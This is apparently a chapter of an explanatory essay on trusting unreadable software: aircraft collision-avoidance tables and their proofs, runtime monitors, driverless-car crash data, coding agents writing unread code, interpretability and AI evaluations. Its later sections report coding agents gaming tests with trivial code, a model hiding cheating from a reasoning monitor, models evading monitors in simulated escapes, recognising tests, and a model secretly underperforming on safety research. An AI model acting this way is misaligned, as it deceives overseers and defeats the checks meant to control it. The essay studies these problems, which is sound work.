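| 2 | One level | 6.5 | 6 | Command |
| 3 | None | 12.4 | 12.6 | Silence |
| 3 | One level | 6.25 | 6.6 | Silence |

With three steps left, it is slightly better to wait, even when the aircraft are at the same height. They may drift apart by themselves, and there is still time to act if they don't.

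This method, called dynamic programming, saves a lot of work because the computer never has to list the possible flight paths, which in the real problem outnumber the particles in the universe. The version that Kochenderfer and colleagues describe needed as many as 10 million states. A desktop computer produced the table in about ten minutes, and it filled 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft once a second and looks up the best action in the table.

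Nobody could read the whole table, but the designers plotted slices of it. One plot showed ACAS X delaying an alert when two aircraft were at nearly the same height, as in the small example. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The experts could explain the odd output once they had studied it, as with the first FORTRAN compiler.

### What the designers offered instead of reading

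Collisions are too rare for flight tests to show that ACAS X prevented them. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate for jet airliners at one per 100 million flight hours. The designers therefore relied mostly on simulation. They replayed radar tracks of more than 100,000 real encounters that had set off TCAS, and generated many more from a statistical model of US air traffic. They also simulated particular procedures, such as landings on parallel runways, and a set of unlikely but very difficult encounters.

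In these simulations, TCAS reduced the risk of a near collision to about 9 percent of the risk with no system, and ACAS X reduced it to about 5 percent. ACAS X also gave 40 percent fewer alerts overall than TCAS. The reduction in alerts was largest, at 56 percent, in routine situations such as two aircraft safely passing 500 feet apart in height.

Results were worse for parallel landings, with 10,363 alerts against 7,580 for TCAS. The designers had left these landings out of the model used to compute the table because they are dangerous only when somebody makes a mistake. As at Intel, the result was limited by how well people had described the problem.

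Pilots also had to find the advice acceptable, since a pilot who distrusts an alarm may ignore it. Over six rounds, a team of experts simulated encounters, reviewed the alerts and asked for changes. They particularly disliked commands that sent an aircraft through the other's altitude or reversed an earlier command. In one encounter TCAS did both, telling the pilot to descend past the other aircraft and then to climb. In the same encounter, ACAS X only told the pilot not to descend.

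The FAA, which led the ACAS X project, began test flights in 2013. The aircraft flew planned encounters, so the flights could show that the equipment worked and that crews found the alerts reasonable, but not how often the system would fail.

ACAS X is also easier to change than TCAS, because engineers can load a new table without changing the code. But every new table needs new evidence, since a small change to a penalty used to compute the table can alter the advice in millions of states.

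### What a proof found in the table

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins universities, checked the table more thoroughly in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They first worked out when each piece of advice is safe. If a pilot obeys "Climb at 1,500 feet per minute", for example, the aircraft follows a known path, and the advice is safe if the other aircraft stays clear of that path. They proved these conditions correct with a theorem prover, then used a computer to compare them with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 grid points, leaving out one recently added command.

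The team found about 15 billion points, or 2.3 percent, where the advice could lead to a near collision and safer advice was available, assuming that pilots took three seconds to respond. In one case, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute toward another that was 1,200 feet above it and descending just as fast. Had both continued, they would have passed through the same altitude early and been about 1,000 feet apart at the closest point. A pilot who followed the table's advice, "do not climb", would have leveled off after climbing about 160 more feet, almost exactly where the other aircraft was heading. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the two would meet, which the designers began improving.

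The 2.3 percent is a share of grid points, many of which almost never occur in flight, so it is not a failure rate. In many of the cases it counts, ACAS X would also have corrected itself a few seconds later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore looked for points where ACAS X gave advice that later commands might be unable to correct. They found between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly pilots responded and how sharply they maneuvered.

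The designers had already found one of the flaws through simulation, so the older method was working to some extent. The proof covered every grid point, including those nobody would have thought to simulate. But it assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight and had no collision avoidance system. It also did not cover situations between grid points, where ACAS X blends the values of neighboring points and can choose an action that is best at none of them. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) later allowed the intruder to change course.

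### Why airliners still carry TCAS

Standards bodies approved the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018, but the US government has not required airlines to switch to it. Pressure to require it grew after January 29, 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In its final report, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended for the first time that the FAA require ACAS X, according to The Air Current, a trade publication. In another article, the publication reports that the FAA agreed to update the standards but did not commit to requiring the new system before that update.

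A new table alone would not have prevented this collision, because TCAS stops giving climb and descend commands close to the ground and the two aircraft met at about 300 feet. AIN (2026) reports that the board therefore also asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely give alerts at lower altitudes.

A House bill would require aircraft that must now carry TCAS to upgrade to ACAS Xa, according to a March summary by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026). In December, congressional leaders reached a deal on a related bill, the ROTOR Act. It includes a 2031 deadline for equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, according to Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*.

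### Squeezing the table into neural networks

The version for large drones, ACAS Xu, can also command turns, which makes its table much larger. In the mid-2010s researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early version of the table. The networks took up less than 3 megabytes, while the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, but they could give different advice in some situations. They also lacked the table's grid, so nobody could check them point by point as Jeannin's team had done.

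Guy Katz and colleagues built a tool to prove properties of these networks, described in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network had six layers of 50 units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Fixing which of the 300 units were at zero would reduce the network to a set of linear equations, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex starts by leaving most units undecided, looks for an input that would break the property, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. This let it handle networks ten times larger than earlier tools could.

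Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks it checked would advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Each proof took about 11 minutes. Proofs of other properties took up to two days, and some never finished. The tool also found mistakes in 35 of 36 networks, which sometimes gave "clear of conflict" the worst score even though the other aircraft was far away and much slower.

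Other researchers adopted these networks as a standard test for verification tools. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues count about 50 verified safety properties. But those properties concern single pieces of advice, and a collision results from a series of them. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran followed the networks' advice step by step, assuming perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight, and found encounters that ended in a collision. Years of correct proofs had not covered the most important property, that following the advice through an entire encounter avoids a collision. The networks were only prototypes, and the ACAS Xu standard published in 2020 uses tables.

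### A simple monitor for a complicated controller

Engineers can also leave the complicated controller unverified and limit what it can do. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor tracks the controller and switches control to an equally simple backup before the situation becomes dangerous. Engineers then need to thoroughly check only the monitor and the backup.

Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must not cross a boundary, and a separate monitor can override the network and brake. The drone's top speed is 20 meters per second and it can brake at 4 meters per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 meters to stop. If the monitor checks the drone's position twice a second, the drone can travel 10 meters between checks, so the monitor must brake whenever it finds the drone within 60 meters of the boundary. If the position reading is accurate and the top speed and braking are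 as assumed, the drone will stop in time whatever the network does.

Jeannin and colleagues suggested something similar for ACAS X, in which a proved check would replace unsafe advice in flight. The US Air Force has used a related system in its F-16s since 2014. It takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has passed out. It has saved more than ten pilots. An industry standard, ASTM F3269, describes how to build such monitors for aircraft with complex software.

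Run-time assurance requires a safe fallback action and a monitor that can detect when to use it. A drone can stop in midair, but an airliner can't, and a car that stops on a highway may cause a crash. The monitor also needs reliable sensors. If it takes over too readily, engineers will be tempted to turn it off. Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, had automatic emergency braking from Volvo, but Uber disabled it while its own software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering. In March 2018 the car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its system avoided a collision in 17.

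### Writing standards for learned software in aircraft

Aviation's usual standard, DO-178, relies on tracing code to requirements, and nobody can trace one weight in a neural network to a requirement. Since 2019 a joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, has been developing a process for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The process concentrates on models that developers train and freeze before use, which avoids the F-15's problem of a controller that keeps changing.

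The European regulator, EASA, calls its approach to machine learning "learning assurance". Developers must define the conditions in which the model will operate, such as the runways, weather and light that a landing camera will see. They must also show that the training data cover those conditions, test the model on data it has not seen, and check that the version in the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

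Requirements for data partly make up for people's inability to read a learned controller, because people can examine the data and notice, for example, that it has no pictures of snow. It is much harder to notice that the data lacks a situation nobody thought of. EASA started with systems that assist people or work under their supervision, so a pilot can still overrule them. That seems sensible, although the experience with mammograms suggests that people are not always good at supervising software.

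### From driving rules to driving networks

Neural networks drove cars long before regulators had to approve them. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, was riding in a vehicle steered by a network trained on his driving when it suddenly swerved at a bridge. He later worked out that the network had been using the grass beside the road as a guide, which was missing on the bridge.

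For the next few decades most developers used networks mainly to recognize objects, and wrote much of the driving behavior by hand. People could find and change a bad rule. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its software let them roll through stop signs, and fixed the problem by disabling that feature. Two years later, Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a single network trained on video clips. If a network learns from human drivers to roll through stop signs, engineers have no rule to delete, so they have to change the training and then test whether it worked.

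Tesla sold this as a system that a driver must supervise. Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. It also relies heavily on learned models, but a separate layer of software checks the paths they generate, which is a form of run-time assurance.

Companies argue for the safety of driverless cars with a safety case, a structured argument like the one Nuclear Electric had to make for Sizewell B. UL 4600, a US standard for these safety cases, lists the subjects the argument should cover but does not set a passing score. Developers usually write the case themselves and need not publish all of it, so outsiders have to judge the cars mainly by how they perform on the road.

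### What the crash figures show

By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company reported about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and about 80 percent fewer with any injury. Its researchers estimated the human rate from police reports of crashes on similar roads in the same cities, then adjusted it for where Waymo's cars drive most and for unreported injury crashes.

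Critics point out that Waymo chose the comparison, and that the human drivers in it include drunk people and people in old cars. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, answered part of this criticism. It counted insurance claims instead of police reports, and found 92 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent car models with modern safety equipment, the reduction was still 90 percent. Waymo's involvement means the study was not fully independent, but differences this large are hard to explain by the choice of comparison.

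The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the US average, human drivers would have caused only one or two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that 275 million miles without one would be needed. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, adds that a good average does not excuse a particular kind of dangerous driving. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin about 20 times in the fall of 2025. They hit no children, so these incidents did not affect the crash rate. The school district noticed the violations on the buses' cameras, and Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars that December.

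Every car also runs the same software, so a rare fault can affect two cars in quick succession. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle and both cars wrongly predicted its path. A recall can fix such a fault across the whole fleet in days, much faster than anyone could retrain human drivers, but a bad update could spread just as quickly.

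### When a company leaves something out

Regulators depend on companies for information about crashes. Since 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required manufacturers to report crashes involving automated driving, although it relaxed the requirement in 2025.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began the fallback Cruise had designed to be safe, which was to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet, making her injuries worse.

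Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting regulators. They tried to play the full video, but the internet connection was poor, and they did not mention the dragging themselves. California's motor vehicle department said it had not seen the part of the video that showed the dragging, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise recalled 950 cars. It later paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over incomplete reports, and admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

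Cruise had a recording of the crash and knew within hours what its car had done, but it did not report this honestly. No safety case or crash-rate comparison can make up for that. An honest report would also have been the quickest way to warn other companies that pulling over can be dangerous.

Newer rules give regulators more ways to check driverless cars. UN vehicle regulators had drafted a global regulation for automated driving by early 2026. It combines a safety case with company audits, track and road tests, and monitoring after the cars go on sale. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. It also makes a company legally responsible for how each car drives and makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator. In California, police had nobody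 to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law, but since July 2026 they can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state.

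## Do these precedents carry over to AI-written code and large neural networks?

People can't read the neural network that steers a car, and many no longer read the code that AI systems write, although they could. Much of this code comes from coding agents, language models that can edit files, run programs and try again when something fails.

### Is a coding agent a kind of compiler?

Since 2025 a number of programmers have defended unread code by comparing coding agents to compilers. Programmers once checked the assembly code that compilers produced, then came to trust compilers and stopped looking. The defenders argue that a coding agent turns English into code much as a compiler turns source code into machine instructions, so people should be able to stop reading the agent's code too. In *Coding agents as the new compilers*, Dash (2026) remembers older programmers losing the habit of checking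 assembly and thinks the pattern may be repeating. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security company Trail of Bits, reports that several people made this argument at a conference for AI engineers.

The history is roughly right, but compilers writing better assembly was only one reason programmers gave it up. *Many can write faster asm than the compiler, yet don't. Why?* points out that experts can still often make a particular program ten times faster by hand, and argues that they don't because hand-written assembly is hard to mix with the compiler's. Agents write in ordinary programming languages, so a person can change one function and leave the rest alone. Programmers therefore have less reason to stop reading an agent's code than they had to stop reading assembly.

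Compilers also had several advantages that coding agents may lack, including repeatability. A compiler normally produces the same output from the same source and settings. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different code each time. *I still care about the code* (2025), an essay from the consulting firm Thoughtworks, therefore calls language models "inferrers" rather than compilers.

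This difference matters less than critics suggest. Compiler updates also change object code, and the first FORTRAN compiler made random choices when planning its output. These did no harm because every choice preserved the program's meaning. A team can also keep the code an agent has written instead of regenerating it. Repeatability matters more when people share only the description. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code* that StrongDM, a security company, released one of its tools as three files of specifications with no code. Users are supposed to give the files to their own coding agents, so each user gets a different program, and a bug in one may not exist in the others.

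Vivek Haldar, who also makes the comparison with compilers, argues that it is enough to give an AI a clear goal and a robust way to measure success. Other communities' experience supports him. With translation validation and Intel's proofs, engineers could check a result without trusting whatever had produced it, but they needed something precise to compare the result with.

A compiler works from source code whose meaning the language standard defines. Trail of Bits tried to show that models make mistakes even with a precise source. It asked three leading models to translate a C function that returns `n + 1` into Python, and all three wrote the obvious translation. If `n` is 2,147,483,647, usually the largest value that this kind of C variable can hold, Python returns the next number, whereas C doesn't define the result. This is weak evidence of a mistake, because C allows any result here,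 including Python's, so the translation preserves the meaning. It would be wrong only if the rest of the program relied on what one particular compiler did.

The imprecision of English is a much bigger problem. Trail of Bits notes that an agent asked to "add error handling to this function" might catch the errors, check the inputs, return an error code or write to a log. No standard defines which of these would be a mistranslation. FORTRAN users could ignore the object code because they had precise source code to read, but someone who ignores an agent's code may have nothing equally precise. Alperen Keles observes that developers now ask the model to explain the code, but he doubts this will work as well once agents stop writing code for human readers.

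Compiler developers can also judge a compiler by standards it can't change, such as the language definition and the output of rival compilers. But a coding agent often writes its own tests and can edit existing ones. Trail of Bits describes a case in which existing tests exposed a bad fix. A user of Vendetect, a tool for finding copied code, ran into a crash and asked Claude to fix it. Claude blamed a function that called itself repeatedly, rewrote it, and submitted the change with a plausible explanation. The crash went away, but so did the tool's output, and the tests failed. A reviewer who had written the original function traced the crash to two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which a Mac normally can't tell apart.

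Compilers improved because many people used the same ones and reported faults in them. A program written by an agent may have only a handful of users, and the bugs they report usually lead to fixes in that program alone. Developers of AI models learn from common mistakes, but they replace their models so often that experience with one model is only partial evidence of how the next will behave.

Most advocates don't propose trusting the agent alone. Dash would keep both automated and human tests, with a named person accountable for them. Monperrus, in *The End of Code Review*, wants agents to review one another's code, with people approving only high-risk changes and code for which somebody must be legally accountable. He argues that human reviewers tend to approve AI-written code because it looks right and passes its tests, so their approval means little. That may well be true, but he offers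 no new data. He also took part in the experiment by Ron and colleagues in which AI-written programs often failed on the same inputs, even when different models had written them. An AI reviewer may therefore miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code.

### A company that banned code review

StrongDM sells software that controls who can use a company's computer systems. In July 2025 three people there formed a team that would write no code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) lists the team's rules, including "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

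The agents soon began to cheat. McCarthy admits that they found `return true` a convenient way to pass narrow tests. Suppose a program needs a function that decides whether someone may open a document, and the only test checks that the document's owner can open it. An agent could write this:

```
def may_open(user, document):
    return True
```

The function passes the test, and it also lets everybody else open the document.

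StrongDM responded with "scenarios", each describing something a user would do with the software from start to finish. The team often keeps them outside the codebase so that the agents can't write code to fit them. A language model judges the results. The team measures success by "satisfaction" rather than by the number of passed tests. Satisfaction is the estimated share of all runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

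The software works with services such as Slack and the login provider Okta, which limit how often a customer can call them. Agents therefore built simulated copies of six services from their public documentation. The team could run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies. McCarthy says such copies had always been possible but never worth the cost.

Hiding the scenarios is better than letting agents see their tests. But Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that similar AI systems write the code and judge it, so they may share blind spots. For example, if an agent misunderstands how Okta removes a dismissed employee's access, it could build the same mistake into both the product and the simulated Okta. According to Willison, StrongDM partly addressed this by requiring its simulated services to work with the popular public software libraries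 for each real service, which gave it a standard from outside the team.

Satisfaction is also a poor measure for security software. If 99.9 percent of runs go well, an attacker will look for the other 0.1 percent. Thousands of runs an hour can support a strong claim about ordinary use, but only if the scenarios resemble that use and the agents don't change the code in the meantime.

McCarthy gave no figures on how often the software failed for customers. Delinea, another security company, has since bought StrongDM. The purchase suggests that the business was worth something, but it is little evidence of the quality of unread code.

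### Who went back to reading?

HumanLayer, a company that makes tools for working with coding agents, also tried to stop reading the code its agents wrote in July 2025. Horthy (2026), in *Why Software Factories Fail*, recalls that the company eventually hit a problem its agents couldn't solve, however carefully people instructed them. While the site was down and users were angry, someone had to dig into code that nobody had read for three months. People at HumanLayer now review every line again, and they agree on the design before an agent starts, which makes the code quicker to check.

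Horthy blames the way developers train coding models. In a typical exercise, a model tries to fix a bug and is rewarded if the program then passes hidden tests. The training doesn't penalize code that will be hard to change, because the difficulty appears only months later. His explanation is plausible, but he concedes that he can't prove it without better ways to measure maintainability. He also sells tools for the planning he recommends.

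OpenAI had a better experience. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product for which OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote all the code in five months, with three engineers at first and later seven. It came to about a million lines, which one of Fagan's inspection teams would have needed almost seven years to read. People could review the changes but didn't have to. The engineers limited how the parts of the program could depend on one another and had software enforce the limits, somewhat as Airbus restricted its code generator.

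For a time the OpenAI team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. This took too long, so the engineers wrote down their rules and had agents do most of the cleaning. Several hundred people at OpenAI used the product, but Lopopolo doesn't know whether such a program will stay coherent over several years. OpenAI's five months is not much longer than the roughly three months after which HumanLayer ran into trouble.

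### What happens when review can't keep up?

Code review was under strain before AI. Kent Beck, in *Party of one for code review*, writes that Fagan's inspections were too tedious and the casual practice that replaced them was too shallow. AI agents made the strain much worse.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year, counting the changes they added to the code. They roughly succeeded:

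| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company also had more active developers by the end, so it produced about three times as many changes in total. On these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

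Quality showed no sign of a sudden drop. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and give little indication of whether the code will be easy to maintain. Developers also undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code.

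A Faros AI report cited by Horthy gives worse figures. In data from 22,000 developers, incidents per change more than tripled where teams used AI heavily. An incident here is a potential outage, security problem or failure that customers notice, so incidents measure harm better than undone changes do. The report doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. The study by He and colleagues was more carefully designed, but it covered a single company and had no data on incidents, so both results could be right.

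Organizations that develop AI also let some code through unread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but this gap disappeared once the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. The rate fell below 30 percent for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI may explain only part of the difference.

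Some engineers now decide case by case what to read. The Thoughtworks essay suggests considering how much harm a fault could do, how likely it is, and how likely somebody is to catch it. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, would let code go unread only where a check is easy to run, frequent and hard to fake. An agent that fixes one kind of minor flaw every night could qualify, but Osmani wants people to keep reading the code that handles logins and billing. Aviation similarly set its strictest rules for software that could bring down an aircraft.

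### Can proof take the place of review?

Trail of Bits wants tools that prove an agent's change preserves a program's intended behavior. Such proofs used to take far too much work for ordinary software. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, finished verifying roughly 8,700 lines of C in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work.

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, whose tools find much of the proof automatically. They succeeded on 44 percent in a version of Rust and 27 percent in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the proof. Those figures are out of date, and in 2026 Rinard's agent wrote an entire compiler with proofs.

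An agent can satisfy a weak specification as easily as a narrow test. Suppose the specification for a sorting function says only that the result must be in ascending order:

```
def sort(items):
    return []
```

If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a proof checker would accept a function that always returns an empty list, because an empty list is in order. The specification would also need to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Somebody therefore has to read the specification carefully to catch such omissions.

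This is manageable for sorting, cryptography and compilers, where people can say exactly what they want. It is harder for a program like StrongDM's, which has to deal with other companies' services and with customers' differing ideas about who should have access. For this kind of software, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis may still be right that a specification would be about as long as the program. Even so, a team could prove a few essential properties, for example that nobody can open a document without permission, and test the rest.

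### Are a network's weights like a compiled program?

StrongDM's *Techniques* explains that the company treated code like the weights of a trained AI model and judged it only by its behavior. If StrongDM's software failed badly enough, an engineer could still open the files and read them, as someone at HumanLayer had to. Nobody can do that with a large neural network, whose weights are many billions of numbers.

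In a 2022 essay, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared a neural network's weights to a compiled program. In his analogy, the network's design corresponds to the processor, and its internal activity corresponds to the contents of memory. Researchers in Olah's field, interpretability, try to work out from the weights what the network is doing, much as FireEye's analysts worked out what SolarWinds' binary did.

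The comparison has led to discoveries. In 2020 Olah and his colleagues examined a network that recognized images and found a rule that people could understand but nobody had written. One unit detected cars by combining the outputs of units that responded to windows, wheels and car bodies, and it responded more strongly when the windows were above the wheels.

But the same network had a unit that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In a compiled program, each instruction has a documented meaning and a variable usually has its own place in memory. A network can spread one concept over many units and use one unit for several concepts, apparently because it has more concepts to represent than units. Olah recognized this problem and argued that researchers had to find the network's equivalent of variables before they could make much progress.

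There is also no source code to compare the result with, unlike at Sizewell B. Even a complete translation of a neural network would show only what it computes, and people would still have to decide whether that was what they wanted. The translation might also be far too long to read, because a large language model contains an enormous number of facts and patterns learned from its training data.

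Researchers made considerable progress on the problem of mixed units. In 2024 Anthropic used a second network to separate the internal activity of one of its Claude models into millions of patterns, many of which represented something recognizable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The patterns were still far from a full account of how the model worked.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team would shift its focus from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult, to safety work likely to produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring its models. These tools let people read parts of what goes on inside a network, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense, so other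 checks are still needed.

### What do AI companies check instead?

AI companies rely heavily on evaluations, sets of tasks that measure what a model can do and how it behaves. An evaluation might check whether a model can break into a computer system, or whether it will lie to finish a task. Like a medical trial, an evaluation doesn't require a theory of how the thing being tested works. But a general-purpose model can receive almost any request, so choosing a fair sample of tasks for it is much harder than choosing a fair sample of eye photographs.

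Companies also monitor the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, for example by ending the program before all the tests had run. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught about 95 percent of the cheating, while one that had access only to its actions caught about 60 percent. When the researchers then trained the model not to write about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

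The written reasoning is therefore readable and useful, but like the source map of a minified script, it may not match what actually ran. Researchers at Anthropic showed this in another 2025 experiment by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

The problem seems to be getting worse. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that checked only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The institute doesn't think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

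Some AI companies have also let outside assessors work inside them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. These groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

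These assessors can see more than an outsider who only sends requests to a finished model, and they have less reason than the company to overlook a problem. Their right to publish gives them some influence, but they lack the authority to get a model changed, which US bank regulators wanted reviewers to have.

### What if the model can tell that it is being tested?

A language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it. An aspirin tablet, by contrast, doesn't change when somebody tests it, and Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during emissions tests only because engineers had programmed them to.

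OpenAI and Apollo Research, one of the groups that now assess OpenAI's models, encountered this problem in 2025. They trained the model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information from users, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that models misbehaved less when they believed this. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognizing the tests.

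A model's performance can also depend on the stated purpose of its work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On comparable programming tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when the described purpose was making models more capable. The drop seemed linked to ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought that openly refusing would arguably have been right in many of these cases. OpenAI's monitors missed most of the underperformance.

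This result undermines testing and service history, two substitutes that worked well elsewhere. A test shows what a model can do only if the model performs at its best, and here its performance depended on a few words about the purpose of the task. Service history didn't help either, because an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no such difference. An aircraft maker can usually identify which part of a design has changed and examine it closely, but OpenAI could not find the exact cause of the change between its models.

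One reply is that people have always behaved differently under inspection, and society has found ways to cope. Restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced, and tax authorities compare what a business reports with what its bank reports. AI companies can do much the same by monitoring models in real use and making tests hard to distinguish from it. Unlike human auditors, they can also run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, changing one word of its instructions each time. OpenAI discovered the underperformance partly by changing how it described the work.

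This reply is a convincing argument against giving up on tests. But auditors of people can also rely on safeguards that may not work with models. A manager who falsifies a report risks prison, and it is unclear whether any threat would deter a model in the same way. Employees who disapprove of a fraud can report it, whereas copies of one model are likely to have the same inclinations. And in 2017 researchers found the code in Volkswagen's software that had recognized emissions tests, and they could read it and show exactly which conditions it checked.

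Interpretability offers a partial equivalent. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers identified internal activity associated with recognizing a test and suppressed that activity. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, which suggested that its good behavior had depended partly on detecting the test. This method works only if the researchers have found the right activity, and they have no source they can check to see whether they missed some.
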